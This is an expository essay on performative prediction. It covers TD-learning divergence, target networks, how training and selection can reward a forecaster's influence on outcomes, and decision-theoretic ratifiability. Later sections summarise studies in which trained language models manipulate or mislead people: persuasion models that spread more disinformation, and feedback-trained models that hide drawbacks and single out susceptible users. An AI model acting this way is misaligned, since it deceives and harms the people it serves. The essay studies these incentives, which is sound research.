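A fragment with one weight shows how this goes wrong. A first state has the estimated value w and a second state has 2w. The first leads to the second, with no reward. If the learner updates on this transition alone, the TD error is 2dw − w and the update is

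w ← w + α(2d − 1)w.

When d exceeds one half, w grows without limit from any starting value except zero, however small the step. With d = 0.9, α = 0.1 and w = 10, the weight rises to 10.8, then 11.7, and exceeds 450 after 50 updates. Each update raises the first estimate towards the second, but the second rises twice as far because they share a weight.

This is the newspaper's multiplier near a fixed point, 1 + s(m − 1), where s is the step α and the slope m is 2d, here 1.8.

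Without the cut, the update is w ← w − α(2d − 1)²w, and the weight shrinks towards zero, which is the correct answer if no reward ever comes. This is the reverse of the A-split example, where the full gradient gives wrong values and the cut gives right ones.

A learner that sees only the first transition is off-policy, meaning it evaluates one way of acting on data from another. To see the effect of the missing data, suppose that the second state returns to itself 90% of the time and otherwise ends the episode, again without reward, and let d be 0.95. The process then visits the second state ten times as often as the first. At those frequencies, updates at the second state lower w by far more than updates at the first raise it, so TD learning converges. If the learner updates both states equally often, w diverges.

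Baird's 1995 counterexample shows the same instability in a problem that looks easy. The problem has six upper states and one lower state, no rewards, and a discount factor of 0.99. The learner evaluates the policy of always moving to the lower state, but updates all seven states equally often. It has eight weights for seven states, so it can exactly represent the true values, which are all zero. The value of the i-th upper state is 2wᵢ + w₈, and that of the lower state is w₇ + 2w₈.

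At the usual starting weights, w₇ is 10 and the others are 1, so the lower state has a value of 12 and each upper state a value of 3. The target for each upper state is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88, and its TD error is 8.88. In one sweep, the updates from the six upper states raise w₈ by 53.3 units, before scaling by the step size, and the update from the lower state reduces it by 0.24. All the targets come from the lower state's value, in which w₈ counts double, so raising w₈ also raises the targets. The weights diverge for every positive step size, even when the learner uses exact averages instead of samples. Updating each state as often as the evaluated policy would visit it restores convergence.

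Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that, for a range of discount factors and any fixed distribution from which a learner draws its states, there is some process and some linear value function for which TD(0) diverges. They also built a nonlinear value function with a single weight for which TD(0) diverges on a three-state process, even when the learner samples states by following the process. As the weight grows, the three value estimates spiral outward, and each update moves them further along the spiral. They called the function somewhat contrived and left open whether neural networks could behave this way.

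Researchers call the combination of shared weights, bootstrapping and off-policy data the deadly triad. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes several ways to restore convergence. Gradient-TD methods perform true gradient descent on the projected Bellman error, which is zero at the TD fixed point, and they converge off-policy when the value function is linear. A learner can therefore follow a true gradient without aiming at the distorted values of the A-split example, as long as its loss has its minimum at the fixed point. Another remedy, from Lim and Lee (2024), adds a penalty on large weights to the update.

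### A frozen target network is retraining inside one learner

The most common remedy in practice keeps the semi-gradient but makes the targets change more slowly. DQN trains one copy of its network and computes targets from another, called the target network. It keeps the target network frozen for many updates, overwrites it with the trained copy, and repeats. In the words of the economics survey, this turns the problem into "a sequence of supervised learning problems".

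Write θ for the frozen weights. If training runs to the end before each refresh, the procedure is

θₜ₊₁ = the w that minimizes the average of (r + d·v(s′; θₜ) − v(s; w))².

Training against a frozen network that is periodically refreshed has the form of repeated risk minimization. The frozen network corresponds to the deployed model, its targets to the outcomes that follow deployment, and each refresh to the next deployment. Refreshing after every update gives plain TD(0), which corresponds to greedy deployment. The whole loop runs inside one computer, where the learner's own computation produces the response to each deployment.

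van der Werf and colleagues prove a convergence condition for any number K of updates between refreshes. With the target frozen, each update must bring any two sets of weights closer by a factor q below 1. Changing the frozen weights by some amount must change the result of an update by at most L times as much. The procedure then converges if

L < 1 − q.

This matches the condition for retraining a forecaster. With sensitivity ε, smoothness β and curvature γ, a small gradient step of size η has q = 1 − ηγ and L at most ηβε. Substituting gives ε < γ/β, the limit Perdomo and colleagues found for full retraining. The fixed point and the condition are the same for every K.

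For their two-state process, q is 0.512 and L is about 0.098, well within the limit. The table applies their bound, which allows for random sampling, to several refresh periods. The figures are the share of the initial error that remains, on top of a sampling-noise floor that doesn't depend on K.

| Updates between refreshes | Remaining after one refresh | Remaining per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
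| 2 | 42% | 65% |
| 3 | 32% | 68% |
| 5 | 24% | 75% |

With longer periods, each refresh makes more progress but the data is used less efficiently, and the periods rank in the same order in the simulations. So a target network is useful in problems where plain TD learning doesn't converge, but gives no gain per sample where it does.

Freezing the target only slows the divergence in the fragment with values w and 2w. A full refit multiplies w by 1.8 at each refresh. With ten steps of 0.1 between refreshes, w grows by about 4.3% per update instead of 8%. Freezing the target does prevent divergence in Baird's counterexample, because the eight weights can fit the seven targets exactly. After a full refit, all seven states have 0.99 times the previous value of the lower state, and the values then shrink toward zero by 1% at each refresh.

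Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, explains the difference for Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and builds its target from the best next action. The analysis assumes a linear value function and no sampling noise. Refreshing the target after every update gives plain Q-learning, and lengthening the refresh period brings the algorithm closer to a full refit. If the refit is stable and the step size lies in the right range, the algorithm converges to the exact solution of the projected Bellman equation for every sufficiently long period. The same holds for soft updates, which move the target a small fraction of the way towards the trained network after every step, if the fraction is small enough.

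Convergence with small steps doesn't guarantee convergence with full refits, or vice versa. With one weight, if the target falls by 2 points for each point the estimate rises, small steps converge but full refits swing ever further out, as on the coast road. If the target falls by 0.9 points instead, full refits converge, but steps that overshoot the target by half the distance diverge. A target network can prevent the divergence in the second case, but a long refresh period would cause divergence in the first.

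In Lee's summary of earlier results, Che and colleagues showed in 2024 that target networks can stabilize off-policy learning when a linear model has more weights than it needs, as in Baird's counterexample. Other proofs add projections or penalties to the algorithm, which then converges to a modified fixed point instead of the original one. For nonlinear value functions, the economics survey reports a 2023 result that a long enough refresh period can stabilize off-policy learning, under assumptions that are hard to check for a large neural network. Van der Werf and colleagues similarly say that they have to assume their condition for nonlinear models because they can't derive it.

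Target networks stabilize learning but don't change its solution, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains for models of people's choices. The solution is still the projected Bellman fixed point, which differs from the true values if the model can't represent them. *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error* (2026) argues for using target networks and similar tricks as little as possible, and for making the learning rule itself robust to noisy errors.

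### What the cut doesn't cover

The cut in TD learning stops the learner from adjusting its later estimates to match its earlier ones. If nobody acts on the estimates, the learner has no other influence on its targets. But suppose an agency publishes its valuation of the company, and banks charge the company less interest when the valuation is high. Then the rewards, like the later estimates, depend on the weights. The TD update leaves out this dependence as well, so the agency is in the same position as the newspaper.

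When an agent instead uses its value estimates to choose actions, a change in the weights changes its choices, and with them the states it visits and the rewards it collects. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy say that their theorem does not apply while the choices keep changing, and that in some examples the choices never settle. More importantly for indifference, the agent is supposed to influence the world. Training rewards it for actions with good consequences, and the cut doesn't change that reward.

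The newspaper becomes such an agent if its printed forecast is treated as an action. The agent prints a figure on Monday, sees by Wednesday how depositors have reacted, and on Friday receives the quadratic score as its reward. It learns the value of each possible figure by TD learning, with a stop-gradient on every target so that it doesn't distort Wednesday's estimates to match Monday's. After enough experience with every figure, its estimates are right, so it prints 100%, the forecast with the highest score. A forecaster trained with a stop-gradient on its own outcomes would settle at 10% or 90%.

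## How training can reward influence despite the cut

Reinforcement learning can credit Monday's forecast with Friday's score, but supervised learning doesn't. In *Partial Agency* (2019), Demski argued that this is why a supervised predictor has little tendency to learn to make its later questions easy.

### Why a single update gives influence no credit

Suppose the newspaper forecasts one bank's fate on Monday and another's on Friday, and a distorted forecast on Monday would make Friday's bank much easier to predict. Some pattern in the network's weights produces the distortion. Monday's update weakens this pattern because the pattern made Monday's forecast less accurate. Friday's update strengthens every pattern that helped answer the easier question, including patterns that had nothing to do with the distortion. Demski compares these unrelated patterns to parasites, since they benefit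 from the distortion without being weakened for it on Monday. Over many weeks they displace the pattern that produces the distortion, and the distortion disappears.

The stop-gradient removes credit for a forecast's effect on its own outcome, whereas Demski's argument concerns a forecast's effect on other questions. His argument assumes that each update credits only the forecast it scores, and that the pattern that distorts Monday's forecast is separate from the patterns that exploit the result on Friday. If the same weights did both, Friday's gain could outweigh Monday's loss. Demski considers that situation fragile because other patterns would soon share the gain, but this assumes the network contains such patterns. He adds that the argument doesn't rule out inner optimizers, and he leaves open whether anyone can formalize it.

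Demski makes a similar argument about Bayesian predictors. Such a predictor assigns weights to many hypotheses and publishes the weighted average of their forecasts. After each outcome, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the outcome. This multiplier doesn't depend on which hypothesis most influenced the published forecast.

Suppose Monday's event has a 50% chance whatever the newspaper prints. A manipulative hypothesis always gives it 40%, and printing about 40% happens to make Friday's question easy. An honest hypothesis gives it 50%, and both make the same predictions for Friday. Friday's outcomes leave their relative weights unchanged, while Monday's outcomes favour the honest hypothesis by about 2% a week on average. Even if the manipulative hypothesis starts with 99 times the weight, the weights are equal after about 225 weeks. By then the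 newspaper prints 45% on Mondays, and the figure keeps moving towards 50%. This correction happens only if the predictor's hypotheses include an honest one that predicts Friday's outcome as well as the manipulative one does.

### When influence surprises the rivals

Demski himself pointed out that the Bayesian argument fails if the manipulation produces events that only the manipulative hypothesis expects. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis gains weight by predicting events better than the other hypotheses do. It gains nothing by making an event easier for all of them to predict, but it can gain a lot by bringing about an event that it expects and the others think unlikely.

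In Demski's example, hypotheses can write to a diagnostic log, and people who read the log act on it, for example by following a stock tip. Suppose the other hypotheses give an event a 5% probability. One hypothesis writes a message that raises the probability to 20%, and it predicts 20%. Its odds against the others then grow by about 15% per prediction on average, so if it starts at odds of 1 to 100, it catches up after about 33 such predictions. The message also makes the event less predictable, raising the uncertainty term q(1 − q) from 0.0475 to 0.16. Demski compares this to a gene that makes the air harder for a whole species to breathe, but slightly less so for its carriers. Natural selection favours the gene even though every animal is worse off.

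The log isn't essential, because a forecast that people use to make decisions can have the same effect. But the example does require that the other hypotheses fail to predict the message, since a rival hypothesis that also predicted 20% would gain just as much.

Training can also reward influence in a predictor like Kosoy's machine, which announces a random draw from its current beliefs. If the machine draws among whole hypotheses, a hypothesis with self-fulfilling announcements gains weight at every draw, and it comes to dominate the machine's beliefs if it starts with enough weight.

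These examples apply less directly to a neural network, because training adjusts the network as a whole instead of reweighting a list of hypotheses. Demski raises the possibility that parts of a large network compete in a similar way.

### Gradients that include the influence term

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways in which a predictor could come to exploit its influence although nobody deliberately runs a gradient through the outcome:

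1. The model searches over possible predictions and chooses the one with the best expected score.
2. Something other than gradient descent selects among models, such as population-based training or economic competition.
3. A model trained only on historical data generalizes to a setting where it can influence outcomes.
4. Developers build powerful models by a process other than gradient-based updates.

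Search and generalization depend on the trained model's reasoning, while selection and non-gradient methods are part of the training process. The list omits gradient methods that include the influence term by accident.

In Hudson's example, an intensive-care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast matches the risk that results from it, so ordinary training keeps moving the forecast back and forth across the threshold. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which denies these patients the extra care. It scores 0.74 under the quadratic rule, while a forecast just above 70% scores about 0.18 but leads to care that saves most of them.

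A score-function gradient would find the 70% forecast. (The name comes from statistics and is unrelated to scoring rules.) In the best-known version, REINFORCE, the model draws a forecast at random from near its current one, and the newspaper prints it. After the outcome, the software adjusts the weights to make that draw more likely, by an amount proportional to its score. The software never differentiates through the depositors' behaviour, but the score already reflects how they responded to the forecast. When the draws are close to 90%, the average update is therefore the full gradient of +1.024, and the forecast rises to 100%. Treutlein and Hudson warn that policy gradients, which include REINFORCE, bring back performative optimality in this way, as does learning a value for each possible forecast.

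REINFORCE is harmless if outcomes don't respond to forecasts. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives an identity for a model that samples one answer, to which it had given probability p, and receives a reward of 1 − p if the answer is right and −p if it is wrong. The average REINFORCE update is exactly half the gradient step on the Brier score, the squared-error form of the quadratic rule. A developer who compared the two methods on archived data would find that they change the weights in the same direction on average.

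Developers already train forecasters with reinforcement learning. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 110,000 events from the prediction market Polymarket whose outcomes were already known, so the model couldn't affect them. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains on events that haven't happened yet. Each evening, three small open-weight models forecast the answers to 500 questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether Dallas's highest temperature will be 84–85°F. The reward for each forecast, given later, is the negative of its squared error. Accuracy and calibration generally improved over eight days of training. On weather questions like the Dallas one, the forecasts couldn't influence the outcomes.

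GRPO, the training method in *FutureWorld*, would also cancel much of the reward for influence. It draws four forecasts per question, scores them against the same outcome and rewards each by its advantage, which is how its score compares with the group's average score. A more predictable event raises all four scores. Some incentive would remain if a newspaper published one of the four forecasts. If p is the published forecast and p̄ is the average forecast, the expected advantage of p changes at the rate 2(p − p̄) as the event's probability rises. A forecast above the average therefore gains if publication makes the event more likely, and one below the average gains if publication makes it less likely. This resembles the incentive of the hypothesis that writes to the log, and it disappears as the four forecasts converge.

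*AlphaBet* (2026) trains forecasting agents to maximize their total score over a series of forecast dates, so an early forecast can get credit for later scores, unlike in supervised learning. The paper proves that maximizing this total is equivalent to closing the gaps between the agents' forecasts and the true probabilities. This equivalence holds only if the true probabilities don't depend on the forecasts. If readers reacted to the early forecasts, the objective would reward an early forecast that made the later ones easy.

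Other methods restore the influence term on purpose. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) introduced performative gradient descent, which estimates how the data respond to the model and aims for the optimal model instead of the stable one. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues, 2026) makes weaker assumptions because its method measures the response directly. At each step, the method deploys the current model and two more models for every weight, one with that weight slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered.

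For the newspaper, this means printing 9% in some cities, 10% in others and 11% in the rest. Runs then occur 9.6%, 10% and 10.4% of the time, so the slope of f is about 0.4. Training can then use this slope to restore the influence term, which lowers the forecast towards 3.1%. Telling 9.6% from 10.4% with reasonable confidence requires about 11,000 banks at each figure. Hamaguchi and colleagues have legitimate uses in mind, such as setting prices.

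### Selection outside the gradient

Developers choose learning rates, compare runs and decide which version to release, all outside the gradient steps. If they base these choices on results after deployment, those results include the model's influence. Treutlein and Hudson give the example of a hyperparameter search, which tries many settings of a learning algorithm and keeps the best. If the search ranks settings by the loss accumulated while the forecasts affect outcomes, it favours settings that exploit this effect, even if every run uses the stop-gradient.

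Suppose the newspaper's model has learned to print an accurate 10% for some banks and 90% for others. Its developers then tune a sharpening factor that multiplies the log-odds of every forecast, a common way to correct underconfident or overconfident forecasts. A factor of 2 turns 10% into 1.2% and 90% into 98.8%. On an archive where 10% and 90% are the true frequencies, this lowers the average score from 0.820 to about 0.805, so the developers would leave the factor at 1. On live results it raises the average score to about 0.865, so they would adopt it. The cut would then have applied only to training the weights, not to tuning the factor.

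Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this problem experimentally in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in the data that the learner itself causes. An incentive to cause such a shift exists if the shift would improve performance, and it is hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist. By this definition, the stop-gradient hides the incentive without removing it, and a change in the training procedure can reveal it.

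They mainly tested population-based training, which trains many copies of a model in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their weights, and randomly varies the settings of all the copies, which here are their learning rates. Between these rounds, each copy still learns by ordinary gradient steps.

In their first "unit test", the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the most accurate prediction for each is zero. But if its second prediction exceeds 0.5, the first number has no variance in the next round. Raising that prediction from zero to just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected squared error and removes the first number's variance from the next round's, so it lowers the total if that variance is above 0.25. Ordinary gradient descent passed the test by keeping the prediction low. With population-based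 training and a large population, learners often accepted a less accurate prediction to make the next round easier to predict.

The second test was a prisoner's dilemma where an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5. The inner training optimized only the current reward, and agents trained this way learned to defect, as Krueger and colleagues intended. Adding population-based training often led them to cooperate, especially with large populations and short intervals between selections.

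Cooperation appeared even when selection took place after every step. A longer time horizon can't explain this, so Krueger and colleagues proposed that selection also favors cooperation because of a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, which raises its current reward. They tested the two explanations separately. An outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize rewards also produced cooperation, but only when it counted rewards from more than one step.

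To isolate the correlation, they used Q-learning with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards. In 10 of 30 runs the agent cooperated most of the time, and this persisted when they extended the runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps. But the agent always learned to defect unless they gave it one artificial memory of a bad defection and began the game as if it had just cooperated.

Their remedy, context swapping, moves learners between parallel copies of the environment. When a learner makes the next question easier, another learner gets that question and looks better by comparison. Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to near normal levels in the two unit tests and eliminated it in the Q-learning runs. However, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time with ten learners and selection after every step.

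Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing an article increased that reader type's interest in the topic, and readers who liked what they saw used the service more. A small network learned to predict clicks. Across 20 matched trials, population-based training with 20 learners improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but the readership and readers' interests also drifted faster. At the same accuracy, it produced more drift than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Context swapping didn't reduce the drift, probably because the copies of the service had diverged so much that the best recommendations differed between them.

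In the simulation, recommendations changed readers by design, so the experiment could only show that selection increases this effect, not how often real systems allow it.

### Choosing which version to release

Even a developer who never uses population-based training must choose which version of the model to release. Noise in training produces slightly different versions, and choosing between them by their live scores can favour versions that happen to steer outcomes.

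Whether choosing among saved versions of a predictor rewards influence depends on how the developer compares them. Suppose one version forecasts a 90% risk for a certain kind of bank and another forecasts 100%. If each version's forecasts are printed in its own city, the 100% version scores higher, averaging 0.892 against 0.820. But if both versions forecast the same banks and only one version's forecasts are printed, the 90% version scores higher in either city. It scores 0.820 against 0.800 where the 90% forecast is printed, and 0.894 against 0.892 where the 100% forecast is printed and the true risk is 94.6%. Requiring developers to compare versions only on shared outcomes would remove this advantage of exaggeration.

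Companies that release chatbots compare versions on separate groups of users. OpenAI's account of an April 2025 update to ChatGPT describes testing a candidate model on a small number of users before release, using their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that users and models affect each other's later behaviour, so the model itself can shift what a test measures. A version might do well because it answers better, or because its users have come to ask for what it is good at.

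Developers can check whether a deployment leaves room for such effects. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes assigning predictions at random, with a 50% chance of each answer, and comparing the outcomes that follow each one. If the outcomes differ, the predictions change what happens. This test suits a film recommender better than a newspaper that forecasts bank runs, because the newspaper would have to publish its forecasts at random.

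### Customers and ratings

Competition between products also selects for influence, based on sales instead of the score. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated this competition with two open-weight language models of eight billion parameters each. A model wrote two messages for the same product, political candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the message the majority preferred. In a variant, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each message.

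Every gradient step here was ordinary supervised learning on fixed text. The reward for influence came from the choice of which text to imitate. If a newspaper kept only its best-scoring forecasts and trained its model to reproduce them, the model's forecasts would move towards 100% in the same way.

The trained models won more often, and usually also misled more. With the variant method, the Llama model won about 56% of sales contests against its untrained version, and misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.60% of its pitches. The Qwen model won 57.5% of social media contests, while disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of its posts. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell, however, from 7.78% to 5.53%. The gains extended beyond simulated customers to real people, who preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. These results show that selection on people's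 reactions rewards influence over them, but they don't measure how large the effect would be for a forecaster, because persuading a customer is different from making a forecast come true.

Training on human feedback has the same structure when the model affects the person before they give the feedback. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) defines an objective as creating an incentive for such influence if every optimal way of behaving makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing.

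Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, then acts and returns to the conversation. Users who choose the harmful action have a good experience in the simulation, which can lead them to rate the model's later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the harmful action. The training credits the early advice with the later rating, just as *AlphaBet*'s objective credits early forecasts with later scores.

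Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic, since few people would have such a good experience. But in a therapy setting, they found that a model can learn to single out susceptible people even if they are only 2% of users, while behaving well with everyone else. They also evaluated the version of each model with the highest reward, as a developer would probably do, so this selection added to the effect of training. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations before training helped in some settings, but in others the trained model became manipulative in subtler ways.

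## Self-consistent forecasts as ratifiable choices

In training, a forecaster finds a self-consistent forecast by publishing many forecasts and observing the outcomes. A forecaster that already knew how its readers react could look for one by reasoning, before publishing anything. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, would call such a forecast a ratifiable choice, meaning one that still looks best to the chooser supposing the chooser has made it.

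### Good signs and good effects

The idea grew out of a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent sees two boxes, an opaque one and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already forecast the agent's choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both.

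| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given the choice. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking one box is worth $900,000 on average and taking both is worth $101,000, so the agent should take one. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice can cause. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so taking both is worth $1,000 more in either case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as a contrast between auspicious acts, which are signs of good outcomes, and efficacious acts, which produce them.

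A newspaper's forecaster can evaluate its reports in two ways. If it weights outcomes by the risk f(p) that goes with each report p, it maximizes S(p, f(p)). If it treats the risk as already fixed at some value q, it maximizes S(p, q), as a stop-gradient update does. In the second case it still has to work out q, which depends on the report it expects to make.

### Choices that survive being made

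Richard Jeffrey proposed ratifiability in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes it as an equilibrium concept for individual choice and explains that Jeffrey designed his system to handle states that depend on acts without using causal notions.

Jeffrey's test separates the decision from the act. The agent supposes that it has made a final decision, works out how likely each state is given that decision, and asks whether a different act would be better. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that has decided to take only the opaque box should expect it to be full, and would gain $1,000 by taking both boxes instead. Taking one box is therefore not ratifiable. Taking both is ratifiable, because an agent that has decided to do so should expect the opaque box to be empty and would lose $1,000 by leaving the transparent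 one behind.

Some problems have no ratifiable act. In Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in the 1970s, a traveller must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted the choice and waits in the predicted city. Once the traveller decides on either city, the other looks safer.

Brian Skyrms modelled such a traveller's choice as a process of deliberation. Suppose that surviving is worth 10 and dying 0, and that the traveller is currently 80% likely to choose Aleppo. Death is then 80% likely to be in Aleppo, so going to Aleppo is worth 2 and going to Damascus is worth 8. The traveller shifts some probability towards Damascus, recalculates and shifts again. If each shift is small and in proportion to the difference in value, the process ends at 50%, where both cities are worth 5 and the traveller has no reason to shift further. This is a deliberational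 equilibrium, in which the choice and the chooser's beliefs about that choice agree.

Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce both built on this idea, but they interpret the end point differently. Arntzenius takes the even split itself to be the rational decision, while Joyce takes it to be the beliefs the traveller should use to judge the two cities. Since the cities come out equal on those beliefs, Joyce concludes that the traveller may go to either.

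The coast road has the same structure. If the newspaper expects to print 80%, it should expect a clear road, and 0% then looks like the better report. But the newspaper can also print 50%, so it doesn't need to waver between the two.

### The oracle game

Oesterheld and colleagues express the forecaster's problem as a game between two players. The first picks a forecast p and receives S(p, q), which rewards matching the second player's belief q. The second picks q and receives S(q, f(p)), which rewards matching f(p), the risk that follows from the forecast. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player could gain by changing only their own.

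Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the equilibria are exactly the fixed points of f. In any equilibrium (p*, q*), the only best forecast given q* is q*, so p* = q*. The only best belief given p* is f(p*), so q* = f(p*), and therefore p* = f(p*). Conversely, if p* = f(p*), then (p*, p*) is an equilibrium because each player's choice is the best reply to the other's.

The bank run therefore gives three equilibria, at 10%, 60% and 90%.

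The result depends on the players choosing simultaneously. Perdomo and colleagues had described a version in which the second player sees the forecast before replying. The reply is then always f(p), so the forecaster receives S(p, f(p)) and picks the performative optimum, which is 100% for the bank.

Randomizing gives the traveller in Death in Damascus a ratifiable choice, but it doesn't help a forecaster whose influence map has no fixed point. However the second player randomizes, a strictly proper scoring rule gives the forecaster exactly one best report, the average belief, and the second player has exactly one best reply to that report. Any equilibrium must therefore be a single fixed point of the influence map. The Covid officials' threshold gives a map with no fixed point, so their game has no equilibrium.

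### The causal assumption behind the cut

Oesterheld and colleagues give conditions under which one forecaster, reasoning alone, would face the simultaneous game. The forecaster must use causal decision theory and believe that its report directly affects its score but has no causal effect on the outcome's probability, f(p). The report and the outcome must be linked in the way the agent's choice and the predictor's are in Newcomb's problem. Under these conditions, the forecaster's ratifiable reports are the fixed points of f.

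The belief that publishing a forecast changes nothing is usually false. In the bank example, depositors read the figure and then decide whether to withdraw their money. A causal decision theorist who understood this would count the effect as a consequence of its report. Its expected score for each p would be S(p, f(p)), whatever it supposed about its own decision, and its only ratifiable report would be 100%. So causal decision theory reproduces the cut only when combined with the belief that publication changes nothing.

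A forecaster's belief that changing its forecast would not change the outcome can be true if readers respond to the forecast they expect. Suppose a newspaper habitually prints a 90% chance of failure for a certain kind of bank, and depositors who know this move their money the night before. If the paper prints 100% instead, the risk is still 90%, and the paper's expected score falls. A causal forecaster would therefore keep printing 90%. An evidential forecaster could take its own decision to print 100% as a sign that depositors had expected 100%, and so print 100%.

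Treutlein and Hudson suggest that the game could also arise without a mistaken belief. One part of a predictor might produce the report while another keeps the beliefs up to date. The first part would match its report to the beliefs the second supplied, without accounting for how the report would change those beliefs. They concede that the two parts might merge. Whether trained networks are divided this way is an empirical question.

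### Emily and the imps

Philosophers have encountered the same problem when asking what people should believe. Epistemic decision theory evaluates degrees of belief by their expected accuracy. In 2013, Hilary Greaves examined cases in which the truth depends on what the person believes.

In one of them, Emily walks through a garden and plainly sees a child playing in front of her. More children wait in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If she believes to degree x that there is a child in front of her, each child in the summerhouse comes out with probability 1 − x/2. Emily must also form a belief about whether each of them will come out. If there are ten children in the summerhouse and her beliefs about them match their true chances of coming out, her expected squared errors are as follows.

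| Belief that a child is in front of her | Chance that each other child comes out | Error about the child in front | Error about the other ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 100% | 50% | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Emily is most accurate overall if she denies what she sees, because this makes the other ten children perfectly predictable. If there were fewer than four other children, honesty would be most accurate, and with exactly four, every belief would be equally accurate.

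Joyce and Weatherson note that this is the only one of Greaves's five cases that is a problem for every theory she considers. Causal decision theory doesn't help, because Emily's belief causes the children to come out. The stop-gradient cut would help, because with the children's behaviour held fixed, the best belief about the child in front of her is always 100%. The only self-consistent set of beliefs is then 100% for that child and 50% for each of the others.

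Causal decision theory agrees with the cut if the story changes slightly. Suppose the children decided this morning, based on an accurate prediction of what Emily would believe. Her belief is now evidence of their decision but does not influence it, so a causal theory that requires ratifiability gives 100%, while an evidential theory still gives 0%. Oesterheld and colleagues draw a general parallel in which Greaves's evidential theory corresponds to performative optimality and the deliberational form of her causal theory yields the equilibria of the oracle game.

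Joyce and Weatherson argue that the bribe in the original case isn't as good as it looks. If Emily falsely denies that there is a child before her, she is also wrong about many conjunctions, such as "this child is here and the first of the others has come out". The quadratic rule counts those errors when it is applied to complete descriptions of the garden, and denial then scores −1, worse than honesty at about 0.001. But a partial denial still beats honesty. If Emily is 40% confident that the child is there and gives each of the others an independent 80% chance of having come out, she scores about 0.006.

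### Deliberating and training

The steps of deliberation correspond closely to those of training. Full retraining is the oracle game played in turns, with each player giving its best reply to the other's last move. Training by small steps with a stop-gradient corresponds to naive learning in game theory, in which a player adjusts its own choice as though the other player's were fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues see no strict divide between deliberation and training, since an agent could run the same procedure while deliberating that a developer runs on its weights.

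The same forecasts are therefore stable in both, so a newspaper that deliberated in small steps would settle on 10% or 90%, depending on its initial inclination. But a deliberator that solved p = f(p) directly could also choose 60%, which is ratifiable even though gradual training almost never ends there.

Ratifiability doesn't rank the three reports. Requiring the forecaster to pick the ratifiable report with the highest expected score would reintroduce a preference among outcomes.

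The main practical difference is that depositors react to the intermediate forecasts during training. A deliberator that moves from 59% to 10% publishes only the 10%, while a newspaper in training publishes every figure on the way. The advantage of training is that the newspaper doesn't have to know f, because the depositors' behaviour corrects its forecasts. A deliberator with a wrong model of its readers would settle on a fixed point of that model, so its forecast would be inaccurate.

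### Learners in Newcomb-like environments

Reinforcement learners can also end up at ratifiable choices without reasoning about themselves. The main results are in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021), which studies environments where rewards depend on both the agent's action and its policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. For example, other drivers treat a self-driving car like any other car if it happens to drive cautiously one day, but they cut it off if they know it always drives cautiously.

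The learners they study estimate a value for each action and increasingly favour the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, a learner that takes one box with probability x earns 10x on average from taking one box and 10x + 5 from taking both. Taking both always looks better by 5, so the learner does it more and more often. Its average reward is 5 + 5x, which falls towards 5 as x shrinks, although always taking one box would earn 10.

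Bell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If a learner's value estimates become accurate whenever its policy settles, and it comes to take only the actions it rates highest, then any policy it converges to is ratifiable. Once the policy has nearly settled, the estimates accurately reflect what each action earns under that policy, so if another action earned more, the learner would switch to it.

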